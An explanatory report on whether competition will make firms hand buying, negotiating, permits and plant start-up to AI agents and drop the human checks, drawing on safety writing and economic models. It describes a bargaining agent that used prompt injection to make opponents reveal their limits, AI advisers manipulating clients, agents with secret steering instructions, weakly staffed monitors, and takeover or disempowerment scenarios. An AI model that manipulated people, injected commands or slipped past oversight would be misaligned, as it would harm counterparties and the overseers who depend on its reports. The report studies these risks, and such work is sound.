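# AI agents in procurement, permitting and deployment: will competition remove the human steps?

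## The human steps from a finished design to its use

After a design is finished, someone still has to buy the parts, agree terms with suppliers, apply for permits, file papers with regulators and put the result into service. A task like these that a person now performs is a *human step*. AI systems can already produce designs. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many actions with tools such as email, payment and web forms, could also take over some of the human steps. Whether they do matters for AI safety, because several authors have counted on those steps as a check. If an AI system only makes proposals, people have to carry them out and can refuse to.

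### The case for an AI that only designs

*Design-only AI* here means an AI system that outputs plans or designs and takes no action in the world. The idea has had several names. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and warned that even a system this narrow is hard to control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, later compared the oracle with two bolder designs in his book *Superintelligence*: the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thought that anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. He did not think this would guarantee safety,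 and an oracle that works as intended can still serve a bad user.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the case more strongly in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012). His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and so can leave the execution out. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with a request to prevent human suffering, for which the output might list two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure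 all diseases, and a person could then choose between them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI from an engineering perspective, as a collection of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than the single mind others had imagined. The design service he described turns a conversation into a technical specification, then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs until some pass. Deployment is a separate, later stage. He called human oversight of such work "not an impediment, but a source of value", because finding out what people want is part of designing.

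The most recent proposal of the four is also the most restrictive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", which are the actions open to a system. They argue that a dangerous agent needs all three. Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals by design and almost no affordances. It takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. They also explain how a user could build an agent around the Scientist AI without altering it. The user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, has other software execute each answer, and feeds the results back in.

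The safety of a design-only system depends a good deal on what surrounds it, especially on whether the people deciding on its designs can meaningfully refuse. They may not be able to, because a person who judges a complicated plan mostly judges a summary of it. *Superintelligence 15* points out that if an AI system is wrong about what people value, and has no sign of the error, its preview of a plan may leave out the detail that would have made them object.

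AI advisers might also manipulate their clients, and Drexler has a partial answer to this. Let *p* be the chance that a client accepts a piece of advice and *V* the value of the outcome if the client does. Training a system to maximise *p* × *V* rewards it for raising *p*, for instance by playing down a fire risk. That reward disappears if the system is trained on *V* alone, because the value of a plan once adopted does not depend on how likely anyone was to adopt it. Drexler concedes that the market may favour manipulative systems anyway, as it favours news stories that attract attention over true ones.

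Whether a pure tool is even possible is also disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, held that even a question-answering system needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't address how ordinary software works. Neither had measurements to offer. The writer Gwern makes a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that even if tools are possible, they tend to turn into agents.

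### A pilot plant, from drawings to operation

Suppose a company of forty people wants to make about 200 kilograms a week of a new solvent in a rented hall at the edge of a town. A design-only AI has produced the piping drawings, an equipment list, the control logic and a start-up procedure. Even if all of it is correct, there is still no equipment in the hall.

At each step after the design is finished, people supply up to three things: *labour*, which is the work itself; *checks*, which are judgments that could stop the work; and *authority*, which is the legal standing to commit an organisation. In a small company, one person often supplies all three, which is probably why people conflate them when they discuss automation.

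**Buying.** A purchasing clerk does the labour of collecting quotes for a reactor vessel, two pumps, a condenser and about thirty valves. A process engineer checks the quotes against the drawings and rejects a cheap pump because the solvent would dissolve its seals. The head of purchasing, who has authority to spend the company's money, signs the order, which obliges the company to pay the supplier.

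**Negotiating.** The vessel maker wants half the price in advance and accepts no liability for late delivery. The clerk writes the emails and makes the counter-offers. A lawyer reads the liability clause and can advise against the deal, and a director has the authority to bind the company to it. The vessel maker is a further check, because it may ask what the reactor is for and decline to sell. Any outside party whose agreement the company needs may refuse, and the company cannot remove that possibility by reorganising its own staff.

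**Applying for permits.** The environmental manager assembles figures on air emissions, waste water and the storage of flammable liquids. The applicant does most of the work, but the most important check is done by an officer in the permit office, who reads the application and may send it back. The company signs only to vouch for the contents, and the permit office has the authority to grant the permit.

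**Filing with the regulator.** A permit application asks for leave to do something. A filing supplies information that the law demands, and often nobody replies. The plant's filings might include an inventory of hazardous substances before start-up and emission measurements every quarter after it. If the regulator files the inventory away unread, the only real check is the company's safety engineer, who may notice while compiling it that the hall will hold more solvent than the fire plan allows. A named manager answers for the filing. (Which documents need a particular person's signature or licence varies by country and trade.)

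**Switching on.** Installation and start-up are part of *deployment operations*, the work of putting a finished design into service: release, installation, commissioning, monitoring and withdrawal. Fitters bolt the equipment together. A commissioning engineer runs the plant on water, checks for leaks and tests the emergency stop. The engineer can refuse to hand the plant over. After handover, the plant manager releases it for operation and a shift operator opens the feed valve.

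Only the last of these steps requires physical work, and an AI agent could pay people to do it. The rest consists of reading, writing, talking and paying, and an agent with an email account and a budget has the tools for nearly all of it. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that confining AI agents to the internet restricts them less than it seems to, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

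The argument for design-only AI requires people to check the work, but an agent can do the labour. If an agent collects the pump quotes and the engineer still studies them, the company saves some of a clerk's time and loses no safety. If the engineer stops studying them and the head of purchasing signs whatever arrives, every signature is still in place, but the bad pump goes into the plant. This is a *nominal approval*, a human signature given without an examination that could have led to refusal. It looks the same on paper as a real check, so an organisation's rule book is weak evidence of what its people examine.

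Drexler draws a similar distinction for research and development. He separates participation, where people act inside a process and may slow it down, from guidance, where they set its objectives and assess its results, and from monitoring, where they watch in order to intervene. He argues that in basic AI research, guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop without adding delay. His argument excludes applications with direct effects on the world, so it does not cover the pilot plant. Checks there often do add delay, because the order waits until the engineer has read the quotes.

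### Four levels of delegation

An organisation can hand over a human step in part. Four levels cover most arrangements, and each has a household equivalent.

| Level | What the AI system does | What a person does | An everyday task at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Prepares material | Acts on it | A tenant asks for a letter about a broken boiler, edits it and sends it |
| Case-by-case approval | Proposes each action | Approves or rejects each one | A calendar assistant suggests a time for every meeting, and its user taps yes or no |
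| Bounded autonomy | Acts alone within limits on money, category or risk | Decides the exceptions | A shopping agent reorders groceries up to €80 a week and asks about anything dearer |
| Full delegation | Acts | Looks at no individual case | A spam filter removes junk mail |

The levels describe labour and checks. They don't change who holds authority, so a company whose agent orders valves unsupervised still has to pay for them. A level applies to a particular use of the software, not to the software itself. Two companies can run the same purchasing agent at different levels, one with a limit of €200 per order and the other with no limit. A single plant will normally mix levels. Its owner might let an agent buy gaskets under bounded autonomy, approve each contract for large equipment, and use an agent only to draft the permit application.

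Case-by-case approval turns into full delegation when there are too many proposals to read. An approver who receives ten a day can read them, but one who receives three hundred approves them without reading them. According to *Superintelligence 15*, checking on an AI system once a day takes little effort even if the system does an enormous amount in between, while having to understand each of its decisions could make everything very slow. Refusal rates and minutes spent per case would therefore be better evidence of how a deployment works than its official level, though a low refusal rate can also mean that the proposals were good.

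Moving down the table can be sensible. In defending tool AI, Karnofsky predicted that developers would let a system skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. He was writing about how an AI system collects data, but a purchasing department could reason in the same way. Safety depends on whether the department drops a review because it has proved unnecessary or because someone else has already dropped theirs.

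### Competitive pressure

A company faces *competitive pressure* to remove a human step because the step costs wages and takes days. A rival that does without it may offer a lower price or an earlier delivery and take the company's customers.

A numerical example shows how these interact. Suppose the engineer's review of the reactor order costs €500 in wages and takes four days, and each day of delay costs the company €1,000. Dropping the review would save €4,500. But the review removes a one-in-fifty chance of buying the wrong vessel, a €300,000 mistake, so it is worth €6,000 and the company keeps it. Now suppose a competitor starts work on the same solvent, the first supplier to deliver will probably win the main customer, and a day of delay costs €2,000. Dropping the review would now save €8,500, which is more than the review is worth, so the company drops it.

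The figures are made up. A company with no rivals would also like to save €500, so cost-cutting alone doesn't prove competition; the effect of competition is to make each day of delay cost more. The €6,000 includes only losses the company itself would bear, so harm to the neighbours from a leak counts only to the extent that courts, insurers or regulators make the company pay for it. Competition can also make the review worth more, where customers leave a supplier after one bad accident.

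The safety literature usually discusses a somewhat different kind of competition. Bengio and colleagues write about AI companies racing to build the most capable systems and states seeking military advantage, and they argue that both contests select for more autonomous AI. The solvent company competes with other chemical companies, and it doesn't build AI but only decides how much of its purchasing and paperwork to hand over to it.

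A government has no market share in the ordinary sense. Four other things press on it:

- Rival states: a ministry fears that another country will have the plant, or the weapon, sooner.
- Rival cities: the solvent company can rent a hall in the next town if permits take three months there and nine months here.
- Budgets: applications double and the permit office may not hire.
- Political deadlines: the mayor has promised an opening before the election.

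Budgets and deadlines can push an office to delegate human steps to AI agents even when it has no rivals. If an office automates a step because it cannot hire, that is not evidence that competition caused the change.

The evidence therefore has to answer two questions. The first is how far organisations have delegated each step to AI agents, and whether they handed over only the labour or the check as well. The second is whether competition leads them to delegate more than they would have anyway because of cost-cutting, tight budgets and better software. A count of deployments can partly answer the first question. Answering the second requires comparing organisations under more and less competitive pressure, or one organisation before and after a rival appeared.

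## The argument that competition removes human steps, and its limits

The usual argument that companies will remove human steps starts from Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same is true of any process with a slow stage.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 for design and 60 for human steps. If AI makes design ten times faster, cutting it to 4 weeks, the project takes 64 weeks, which is only 1.56 times faster. (In general, when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10.) Even instant design would leave 60 weeks, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

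Halving the human steps would have saved 30% of the original schedule but would now save 47% of what remains, so a manager who wants to cut time will probably look at those steps first.

Halving the human steps saves the same thirty weeks with or without AI, though, and a company waiting for a single plant values those weeks about equally whether the design took forty weeks or four. The argument is stronger for a company that runs projects back to back. Without AI, halving the human steps would raise its output from 0.52 projects a year to 0.74. With AI design, it would raise output from 0.81 to 1.53, a gain more than three times as large.

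The arithmetic also doesn't distinguish labour from checks, and some of the thirty weeks could come out of labour alone.

### Bottlenecks inside AI companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests such systems for dangerous behaviour. It uses "handoff" to mean that these companies delegate their own research and development to AI agents, first the work, then its review, and then the decisions. Each task that people hand over makes the remaining human tasks a larger share of the total time, so each further handover brings a bigger speed-up than the one before.

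Their most striking figure comes from the AI developer Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without any waiting, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. But an idle session costs very little, and one busy person may keep five going at once, each waiting four-fifths of the time. The figure suggests that people set the pace of these sessions, but we can't infer from it how much sooner Anthropic would have its next model without them.

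According to Pistillo and colleagues, the three kinds of delegation have advanced very unevenly. Labour has mostly gone to AI, with Claude writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Authority has stayed with people, who still make the large decisions, such as whether to release a model.

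I would not read this as competition abolishing a check that used to exist, since nobody ever read millions of agent transcripts by hand.

This check did not expand as the work increased. The AI companies also expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one, because each model helps to build the next, whereas a solvent maker has no comparable advantage to gain by racing.

### The price of a check

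The solvent company's choice about its engineer's review is one case of a general rule. Write *V* for the value of the time saved, Δ*p* for the added chance of failure, *H* for the total harm a failure would do and *b* for the share of that harm the company itself bears. The company drops the check when

*V* > Δ*p* × *b* × *H*.

Suppose that skipping a review saves $200,000 and adds half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. The added expected damage is $500,000, so for society as a whole the review is worth keeping. A company that bears 10% of the harm has an expected loss of only $50,000, so it drops the review. It would keep the review if it bore more than 40% of the harm, because its expected loss would then exceed the $200,000 saved.

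A share as low as 10% is plausible. A company with $10 million in assets can't pay more than $10 million, whatever a court awards, and neighbours may struggle to prove which plant made them ill.

Competition enters mainly through *V*, and it can defeat a check even when companies bear all the harm they cause. Much of what a company gains by being first is business that its rival loses. Suppose two companies each save $50,000 in wages and delay by dropping the review, and that a company which drops it alone also takes $550,000 of business from the other. Both bear the full expected damage of $500,000. The first company's results are then:

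| | Rival keeps the review | Rival drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the review | $0 | −$550,000 |
| Company drops the review | +$100,000 | −$450,000 |

The company is $100,000 better off without the review, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop the review, and each ends up $450,000 worse off than if both had kept it. A rule that bound both companies would help, and so would a customer who demanded the review from both. If there were less than $450,000 of business to win, each company would keep its review.

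### A model of rivals that automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a trap with the same structure, but the harm is lost customers instead of accidents. Its model has *N* identical companies in one industry. Each chooses what fraction of its tasks to give to AI, which costs less per task than a worker. Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to integrate. Output is the same whether AI or a worker does the task.

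The workers spend part of their wages on what the industry sells. A worker who loses a job recovers only some of the lost income, through a new job or public support, and so spends less. All *N* companies share the fall in sales equally, so a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand.

This example puts some of their illustrative values into dollars. A task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. The integration cost of the next task rises by $1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated. A company stops automating when that cost reaches its saving minus its own share of the lost sales, or 70 − 35/*N*.

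| Companies in the industry | Share of tasks each automates | Share that would maximise their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

A monopolist bears all the sales lost to automation, so it stops automating at the right point. In a fragmented industry, each company ignores nearly all of those losses and automates twice as much as would be best for the companies jointly. Half of this excess appears with only two companies. Companies that foresee the lost sales still automate too much, because automating is the better choice for each company whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task, equal to the demand loss that the company ignores, would correct the excess, while a universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave it unchanged.

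The result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then adds to demand, each company captures only 1/*N* of the benefit, and competitive industries automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, because workers displaced in the past have had large and lasting earnings losses. They do not estimate their theoretical model on data from real industries.

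The sharing of harm is the part of the model that applies to human checks. If one solvent plant explodes and customers turn away from the whole industry, each of twenty producers bears perhaps a twentieth of the lost trade, so each has little reason to prevent the explosion. An extension of the model, in which AI also raises output, applies too. Each company expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but these gains cancel out when they all do it, as they do for the two companies in the earlier table.

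The wage mechanism does not apply to human checks. Few people work as checkers, so their spending hardly affects any industry's sales. A company can also drop a check without dismissing anyone, for instance by telling its engineer to stop reading quotes. In the basic model, output is the same whoever does a task, so there are no errors for a person to catch.

The claim about fragmentation needs the most care. It holds for harm that falls on the industry itself. If the harm falls on the people next door, a monopolist ignores it as readily as a small producer does, and merging twenty solvent makers into one wouldn't protect them. (A large company does at least have more assets for a court to seize.)

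Less rivalry can mean more automation. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that hire from the same local pool of workers and have the same investors. When one company hires, it pushes up wages for the others. Shared investors care about that increase, unlike the owners of ordinary rivals, so they have an added reason to prefer machines. The study uses mergers between institutional investors to test for a causal effect, and concludes that common ownership drives automation. It measures automation by patents, which are only distantly related to purchasing or permits. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that competition always pushes towards fewer people.

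### Tools, companies and selection

Several writers have argued that the pressure goes well beyond single checks. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents are worth more commercially because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out their suggestions. Gwern also argues that they become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

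Events have supported the commercial claim fairly well. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that somebody connected OpenAI's language model to a command line and tried to make it autonomous within weeks of getting access in June 2020. Web access, plugins and start-ups building agents followed. This is good evidence that people will let software do the work, but weaker evidence that they will remove human checks, since an agent can do everything up to the final step and then ask a person for approval.

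The value of skipping human approval also depends on how fast the surrounding business moves. A trader who approves each order by hand loses to a machine that reacts in milliseconds, but a buyer who takes four days to approve a reactor vessel loses very little, because the vessel takes six months to build.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a whole economy moving in this direction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story of the "production web", companies adopt software that can do more and more of a manager's job. The most automated companies make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. People find it increasingly hard to understand or stop what the companies are doing, and production eventually consumes resources that humans need to survive. No AI system has to plan this, and if one company slows down, others take its place.

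The story depends on automated companies gaining from one another's speed. An agent that can negotiate a contract in a minute saves little time if the supplier's lawyer takes days to reply. The advantage of automating is therefore small when only a few companies do it, and grows as their trading partners automate too. Adoption could look slow for years and then speed up, so a slow start is weak evidence against Critch's story.

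His story also depends on companies that can run without human discretion. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains why owners give managers discretion. A manager with orders to buy a material at a fixed price would keep paying it after the market price fell, and might not act on a rumour that the supplier is in trouble with its regulator. Nobody can list such events in advance, and Fagan observes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion. He still expects full automation without oversight to become efficient in some domains, starting with simple businesses such as a newsletter that collects articles, emails them and takes payments. Such businesses seem a more likely starting point for a production web than a solvent plant.

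In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution by selection needs only variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in success. Applied to purchasing, the argument is that companies differ in how much they delegate to AI agents, managers copy what seems to work elsewhere, and the companies that delegate more grow faster. Human checks would then disappear across an industry even if no executive had reasoned about whether to keep them.

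Selection can be worse than deliberate choice because it acts on results that people can see. In the earlier example, skipping a review saves $200,000 per project but adds a 0.5% chance of a $100 million loss. If companies bear the whole loss, one that skips the review on twenty projects saves $4 million but can expect $10 million in losses. Yet about 90% of such companies will have no accident in those twenty projects. They will look better run, and others will copy them.

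Earlier waves of automation offer some evidence of how strong this effect is. Companies also learn from other companies' accidents. An insurer that covers a thousand such projects should expect five disasters, and it can set premiums to reflect the missing review long before any single client notices a problem.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and officials, who can withhold their cooperation. Competition encourages each institution to replace those people with AI. As it does so, it has less reason to respond to what people want, and their other means of influence, such as voting and consumer choice, also weaken.

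Keeping human checks may not be enough to make automating the labour safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Similarly, a process engineer who hasn't chosen a pump in five years might well not notice that one has the wrong seal.

The larger claim is much harder to test because it concerns whole societies over a long period, and counting purchasing agents could not confirm or refute it. Its weakest part is probably the inference that people will lose power once their labour is no longer needed, because people can hold legal authority without doing any of the work, as shareholders and retired voters do. Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that such authority may not last once nobody depends on the people who hold it.

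### Why a company might keep a person

All of these arguments treat a human step mainly as a cost. In many processes, how well that step is done also affects the value of all the other steps. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the qualities of the steps multiply. Ten steps that each go right 99% of the time give a good product 90% of the time. If one of them falls to 80% and the others stay at 99%, the product is good only 73% of the time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

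*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, so counting tasks one by one gives the wrong answer. Gans explains the idea for general readers in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling. In the solvent company, an engineer who no longer collects quotes could spend longer studying them, and each mistake the engineer catches would save a more valuable project.

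This is a real reason to keep people, but only while they do the step better than an AI system would. Once the AI is more reliable at that step, the same multiplication favours replacing the person. Gans and Goldfarb also find that several tasks can be automated at once, so people who have kept the last step for a long time may still lose it.

The need to check AI output is another obstacle to removing people. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He added that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, where human oversight is worth more. If a competent person still has to check the result, the company saves less than the AI's speed suggests.

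However, the company may economise on checking instead. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that divides a sequence of steps between workers and AI to minimise its costs. The company can link several AI steps into a chain and have a person check only the final output. This check costs the same however long the chain is. Giving a step in the middle back to a person breaks the chain and adds another checkpoint. The company may therefore give a step to AI even when a person would do that step more cheaply in isolation.

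How many human checks competition removes depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose a purchase has three AI steps, each check takes an hour, and the AI repeats the work until it passes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking every step takes about 3.2 hours on average, and checking only the final result takes about 1.2. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking every step takes 6 hours and checking only the final result takes 8, because all three steps succeed together only one time in eight. As AI becomes more reliable, competition therefore removes the intermediate checks first and leaves the final one.

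This argument applies even to a company without rivals, so a company's removal of its intermediate checks is poor evidence of competitive pressure. Demirer and colleagues find some support for their model in data on real work: steps done by AI cluster together, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The data show who does the work but provide little information about how carefully anyone checks it.

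The example also assumes that the final check catches every mistake. That may be nearly true for a written report. But in the pilot plant, a trial run on water would not reveal that the solvent dissolves a pump's seals, whereas one of the intermediate checks would have caught this.

Even the final human check can become a formality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable. For example, if reading a proposal properly costs a reviewer $50 of effort and one proposal in twenty is bad, a bonus of $1,000 for each error found makes reading worthwhile. If only one in a thousand is bad, the bonus has to be $50,000.

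A company can get around this by deliberately inserting flawed proposals and measuring how many its human reviewers reject, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies. American airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds for the same reason. Such a test also shows whether reviewers are really checking proposals or just approving them, which a count of signatures can't show. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86% of the time, although that number is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

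Whether automation leaves people more time for checking is partly a choice. Chan and colleagues note that automation can free researchers from routine work and produce detailed logs for them to inspect, but it can also generate far more output than they can review. They add that an organisation with enough capacity for oversight may still forgo it because of cost or negligence.

Liability is the most direct remedy, since it raises *b*, the share of the harm that a company bears. It works best where the harm is easy to trace and the company can afford to pay. Compulsory insurance helps when the company can't pay, if the insurer charges more for a missing check or refuses cover without one. Where victims can't identify who harmed them, or the damage exceeds what insurers will cover, *b* stays low. Liability also doesn't remove the prize for being first, which was enough to trap both companies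 in the earlier table even though they bore all the harm.

Some customers will pay to keep a person in the process. A drug maker that buys the solvent might insist that a named engineer approve every batch. If it pays an extra $300,000 a year for this, the supplier has a good reason to keep the engineer, and competition favours the human step. But the customer usually sees only the signature, not the examination. Unless the customer audits it, a supplier under pressure can keep the engineer on the payroll and collect the premium while no longer giving the engineer time to examine the batches.

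Finally, much of the time that human steps take is spent waiting for somebody else, and a company can't shorten that wait by dropping its own checks. Say that of the 60 weeks in the opening example, the company's own staff account for 12, while the vessel maker and the permit office account for 48. If agents cut the 12 weeks to 1, the project takes 53 weeks instead of 64, a saving of 17%. That is much less than the 47% that made removing human steps look attractive. Even with instant design and no internal work, the project would still take 48 weeks.

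Applicants who use AI can even lengthen the queue. A permit office that decides 100 applications a month can keep up with 95. If AI makes applications easier to draft and the number rises to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year a new applicant waits an extra 2.4 months. Software teams have a similar problem when AI-written code arrives faster than reviewers can read it.

While the queue lasts, applicants can't remove the office's check, and neither can competition among solvent makers, though that competition gives them all a reason to complain to the mayor. The office can respond by hiring more officers, giving some of the reading to an AI system, or telling its officers to spend less time on each file, which needs no new budget.

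## Experiments with AI that bargains, buys and drafts permit documents

Competition can remove a human step only if AI agents can do the work. Researchers have mostly tested this on bargaining, probably because a price is easy to score. They have also had agents run a simulated shop for a year and draft parts of environmental reviews.

### How to score a bargain

Suppose the solvent company will pay at most $10,000 for a pump, and the supplier will accept no less than $7,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*, which each side keeps secret. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal. The $3,000 difference is the *surplus*, which they divide by bargaining. At a price of $8,000, the company gets $2,000 of the surplus, or two-thirds, and the supplier gets $1,000.

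The *deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. It is a poor measure on its own because an agent that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate, and some deals are worse than no deal. If the agent pays $10,400, the company loses $400 compared with walking away. If the supplier's limit were $11,000, no price would suit both sides, so any agreement would be a mistake by at least one of them.

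One overall score multiplies the deal rate by the average share of the surplus the agent gets in the deals it makes. An agent that closes every possible deal and gets half the surplus scores 0.50. A tougher agent that closes 80% of them and gets 70% of the surplus scores 0.56, though a company that cannot start its plant without a pump might still prefer the first agent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, used this score to compare thirteen language models, twelve of them from around early 2026. In their test, TERMS-Bench, each model bargained over a single price 1,800 times, as buyer or seller. The opponent was a program that made and accepted offers by fixed rules and used a language model only to put its decisions into words. Differences in the results therefore came from the agents, not from some of them facing easier opponents.

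All twelve recent models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but some got better prices than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 0.52. On the pump, that gap would be worth about $500.

The thirteenth model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It closed only 52% of the possible deals and scored 0.19. A one-line formula that moved each offer 30% of the remaining distance to its limit scored 0.39.

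In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. In these cases, twelve of the thirteen models never reached an agreement, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached one about once in 600. Some models broke the rules of the test, for instance by bidding past their own limit, but in no more than about 2% of negotiations.

### Instructions, tone and tricks

An agent's results also depend on what its owner tells it to do. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for a bargaining agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

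Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but the two sides together gained less.

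The competition did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Some evidence suggests that the result extends to people. The agents also bargained with 259 humans, whose ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with those from other agents.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, putting commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position. It then replied "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever an offer fell short of what the opponent had revealed. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the competition. The best all-round agent had more conventional instructions, to prepare thoroughly before bargaining and keep its notes private. It reached a deal 81% of the time.

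The injection attack is probably the more important finding for a purchasing department. A hidden command in an email wouldn't make a human clerk reveal the company's limit. A person who approves the final price might not notice the leak, because $9,900 for the pump is still within the $10,000 limit. The reviewer would catch it only by reading the conversation or knowing what similar pumps cost.

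The competition can't show how often the trick works on newer models, which do far better than GPT-4o-mini at ordinary bargaining. Newer models still respond to an opponent's tone in ways that cost them money. In some of the negotiations that Zhang and colleagues ran, the opponent's wording accurately signalled how tough it was. All thirteen models did slightly worse with these signals than without them. Friendly wording led them to concede too much.

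### What the weaker agent loses

Competition in the market for agents depends on how much a company loses when its agent is the worse one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) to its o3 and o4-mini (April 2025). One agent tried to sell a real product, such as a car, a phone or a house, and another tried to buy it within a budget. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

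The study used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as its example of a strong agent. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. A weaker model in the buyer's place paid roughly 1% to 2% more than that. A weaker model in the seller's place did much worse, with prices 7% to 14% lower. (Zhu and colleagues describe this as the seller earning less, but the figures are for the price. The seller's profit, after the cost of the goods, fell by a larger percentage.)

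The list price probably explains much of the difference between buyers and sellers. If a strong buyer gets only 6% off, a weak one who pays full price loses little. A weak seller has no such protection and may accept any price down to cost. The solvent company also lacks this protection when it buys a custom-built reactor vessel, which has no list price.

The percentages also have limited generality. They come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the average.

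Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied negotiations closer to a company's purchasing. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want around 80 units or around 40. The two agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The three strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, came out in the last four months of 2025.

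The benchmark for the agents was a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is its best reply to the other's and each side updates its beliefs about the other after every offer. For example, a supplier who sees a buyer turn down a large order would think low demand more likely. Perfectly rational agents would agree in 1.25 rounds on average and create all the value available.

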